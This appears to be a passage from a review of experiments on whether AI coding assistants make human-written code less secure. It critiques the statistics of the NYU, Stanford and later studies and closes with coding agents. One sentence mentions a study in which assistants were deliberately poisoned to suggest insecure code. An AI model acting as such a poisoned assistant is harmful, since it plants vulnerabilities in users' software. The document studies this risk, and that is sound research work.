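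On the database task, the assistant often built the command by joining pieces of text, as in the first line here:

```js
db.query("INSERT INTO STUDENTS VALUES ('" + name + "', " + age + ")");
db.query("INSERT INTO STUDENTS VALUES (?, ?)", [name, age]);
```

The first line is open to SQL injection because a name that contains a quotation mark can change the command. The second line is safe because the database receives the name separately and treats it only as data.

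### How strong the Stanford evidence is

Perry and colleagues report at least one statistically significant difference on every task, but the measure changes from task to task. It is the share of insecure answers for encryption (p = 0.017), the share of secure answers for signing (p = 0.039), and one particular mistake for the file task (p = 0.019). With so many possible comparisons, a few will probably fall below 0.05 by chance. The signing result also depends on only four secure answers in total. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better than the chi-squared test the researchers used, gives a p-value of about 0.07.

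The SQL injection result has a different problem, which is that the paper's text and results table give different figures. In the text, 36% of the assisted group and 7% of the control group (one person) wrote vulnerable code (p = 0.041). In the table, the control figure is 21% (three people). The table is probably right, since its figures add up to all 14 control participants. With three people, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.3.

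The researchers also ran a regression for each task to estimate how access to the assistant changed the odds of a secure answer, adjusting for whether participants were students, whether they had taken a security class, and how long they had been programming. None of the five results was statistically significant after the researchers applied a standard correction for running five tests (Benjamini-Hochberg), which required the lowest p-value to be below 0.01. The lowest was 0.018, for encryption, and the other four ranged from 0.166 to 0.562.

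Pooling all five tasks gives p = 0.056, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The estimated effect is large, with the odds of a secure answer about half as high with the assistant as without it. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.28 to 1.02 times the control group's odds, which just includes no effect. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because each person contributed several answers and none of the variables listed for the regression accounts for that.

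"Significantly less secure" is therefore too strong a summary of the whole study. The study also isn't evidence that the assistant was harmless, because an experiment with 14 control participants can easily miss a large effect. The results on four of the five tasks point towards harm, and the best single estimate of the effect is substantial.

### Confidence in insecure code

On every task, assisted participants rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than control participants did. Among those whose encryption code was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 out of 5 in the assisted group and 2.0 in the control group, but only two control participants wrote insecure encryption code. Perry and colleagues report these averages without a significance test.

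Within the assisted group, people who gave secure answers trusted the assistant less. On the file task, their average trust was 1.5 out of 5, compared with 4.0 among those who gave insecure answers. Secure answers also tended to differ more from the assistant's output, and 87% of them required significant edits. One participant, unsure about a detail of the key, said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now". Trusting the assistant may have led people to miss mistakes, but people who knew more about security may also have had better reasons to distrust it.

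### Why the two studies may disagree

The NYU and Stanford experiments differ in so many ways that no single difference can be isolated.

| | NYU | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 58 students | 47, mostly students |
| Language | C | Python, JavaScript and C |
| Typical bugs | Memory errors | Weak cryptography, unsafe paths, SQL injection |
| Task | One program with 11 functions to write | Five short, separate tasks |
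| Time | Two weeks | Two hours |
| Assistant | Short suggestions at the cursor | Responses in a separate panel |
| Model | code-cushman-001 | codex-davinci-002 |
| Main security measure | CWEs per line | Security rating of each answer |
| Statistical question | Is the assisted group more than 10% worse? | Do the groups differ? |

The last row shows that the two headlines could both be true, since a small harm could be statistically significant and still fall below the NYU team's 10% limit. But the harm in the Stanford estimate is far above that limit, so this can't be the whole explanation.

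The assisted group's advantage in the NYU data disappears when bugs are counted per function, so the choice of outcome measure matters. The Stanford measure also ignores the length of an answer. Counting per function brings the two studies' results a little closer together, but the NYU data still contain nothing like the Stanford gap.

The Stanford study gives some support to the idea that language and type of bug explain the difference between its results and NYU's. Participants with the assistant wrote less secure code on the four tasks in Python and JavaScript, but not on the task in C, which Perry and colleagues point out agrees with the NYU result. This support is weak because no participant directly copied the assistant's output on the C task. The assistant kept answering in JavaScript or Go, and people struggled to get any C out of it. The researchers traced some of the mistakes in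 C to the assistant, so it had some influence, but the task provides little evidence about what happens when programmers accept suggestions in C.

*A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, Asokan and Nagappan, 2023) puts the difference in models first among explanations for the contrast between the NYU and Stanford results. The quality of suggestions can clearly matter. In a laboratory experiment by Oh and colleagues, professionals were more likely to write insecure code when someone had deliberately "poisoned" their assistant to suggest it. But neither the NYU nor the Stanford model was poisoned, and Perry and colleagues describe theirs as the more powerful of the two. Nobody has given programmers the same tasks with each model, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

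Explanations based on the interface and the time limit are also plausible, but they are conjectures because neither study varied these conditions. People who receive a complete answer in a panel may be less likely to look up how to do the task safely, and people with two hours may check less than people with two weeks. Even with the extra time, students at NYU left bugs in the suggestions they accepted.

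In *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated Code*, Egli and Balebako (2026) describe the field as fragmented, with findings that vary by study design. They propose giving people and models identical tasks and checking the results automatically. That would make studies easier to compare, though automatic checks can miss bugs.

### Three later experiments

Asare and colleagues designed their experiment partly to follow up the first two. Their 25 participants, mostly graduate students, each solved two problems in C, one with GitHub Copilot and one without, and had an hour for each. One problem was to write a sign-in function. The other, which turned out to be harder, was to write a function that carries out a list of transactions from a file. Two reviewers independently checked every solution for 11 or 12 possible weaknesses and scored it from 0 to 100, where 100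 means they found none.

On the sign-in problem, the average score was 77 with Copilot and 81 without. On the harder one it was 57 with Copilot and 50 without. Neither difference was significant (p = 0.44 and 0.36), yet Asare and colleagues conclude that Copilot may improve security on difficult problems. The data are too weak to support that conclusion, since the seven-point gap amounts to less than one weakness per program and comes from only 18 valid solutions. Of the 17 people who solved both problems, eight scored higher with Copilot and nine scored higher without it.

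The study also doesn't show that Copilot made no difference, because it may have been too small to detect one. On the harder problem, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 11 points worse with Copilot to 25 points better. Ruling out a meaningful difference requires a margin that defines "meaningful", like the one in the NYU team's non-inferiority test, and none of the three later experiments had one.

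*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers hired freelance developers to write part of a Python web application that let users register, log in and manage a list of links. They analysed results from 159 developers in three equal groups: no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini, and the paid version. All the developers knew that security mattered. Each working program got one point for each of five security problems it avoided.

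| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working programs | 47 | 41 | 50 |
| Average security score (out of 5) | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| Open to SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |

Jost and colleagues report no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.077), though average results were better with Gemini. In their regression, paid Gemini raised the odds of avoiding a given problem by 54% (95% confidence interval 6% to 125%). The p-value for that comparison is 0.025, or 0.065 after correcting for the comparison of three groups. The researchers chose a sample size large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. Their finding of no significant difference is therefore compatible with anything from almost no effect to a useful improvement.

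The experiment's groups may not be fully comparable, because the researchers excluded some developers after forming the groups. Of the 189 people who finished the task, they excluded 30 who had used the wrong AI tool or had not used one when they should have.

Programming experience had a clearer effect. Developers with about five more years of experience had 23% higher odds of avoiding a given problem, according to the regression table (the text of the paper also gives 43%). Security experience had no significant effect.

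These results count against the idea that assistants are harmless in C but harmful in web code, because the task was in Python and covered passwords and SQL injection, which are close to the subjects of the Stanford tasks. However, Gemini is several years newer than Codex, so better models could explain the change. Confidence also differed little between groups. Developers rated the security of their own code at 5.2 on average without AI, 5.4 with free Gemini and 5.5 with the paid version.

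In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional developers do two tasks in Java, one with Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and one without. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to let a program read a user's Gmail account through OAuth, which gives programs access without revealing the user's password.

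With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers produced working code for the harder task, OAuth, compared with 10 of 22 without it. But no solution to either task was fully secure, although the developers knew that the researchers would assess security. For example, none of the encrypted connections checked that the server's certificate matched the server's name.

Mousavi and colleagues conclude that Copilot added no risk in this setting. Their results are weak evidence for this, because when everyone makes the same mistakes, one group can hardly do worse than the other. If Copilot doubles the number of insecure programs that work, it may also increase the number that people put to use.

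Most of the developers nevertheless believed their code was secure, with or without Copilot. Only two deliberately mentioned security in their requests. When the researchers later asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices, it corrected 13 of 14 cases in which a connection could use an outdated encryption standard. Asking would therefore have helped, but Copilot still missed several of the mistakes in the OAuth task.

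### Coding agents

All of these experiments tested assistants that suggest code or answer questions, but many programmers now have agents write their code. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have assigned programmers to work with or without an agent and compared the security of the resulting code.

The closest study, *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), had no control group. The researchers interviewed 15 professional developers and watched them do security-relevant tasks with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. None of the developers they observed mentioned security requirements in their first request, even when they had just discussed the relevant dangers in the interview. Bappy and colleagues argue that agents move security from the writing stage to the review stage, where it competes with time pressure.

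Data from real projects suggest that human involvement could matter. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, a scanner found vulnerabilities about 3.8 times as often in code changes written almost entirely by agents as in changes written by people alone. For changes that people and agents wrote together, the rate was about 1.2 times the human rate. This was not an experiment, so part of the gap may exist because people give agents different kinds of work, or take less care over projects where they let an agent write everything. Controlled tests such as *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), which compares 400 web applications from two agents, avoid that problem but have no human participants.
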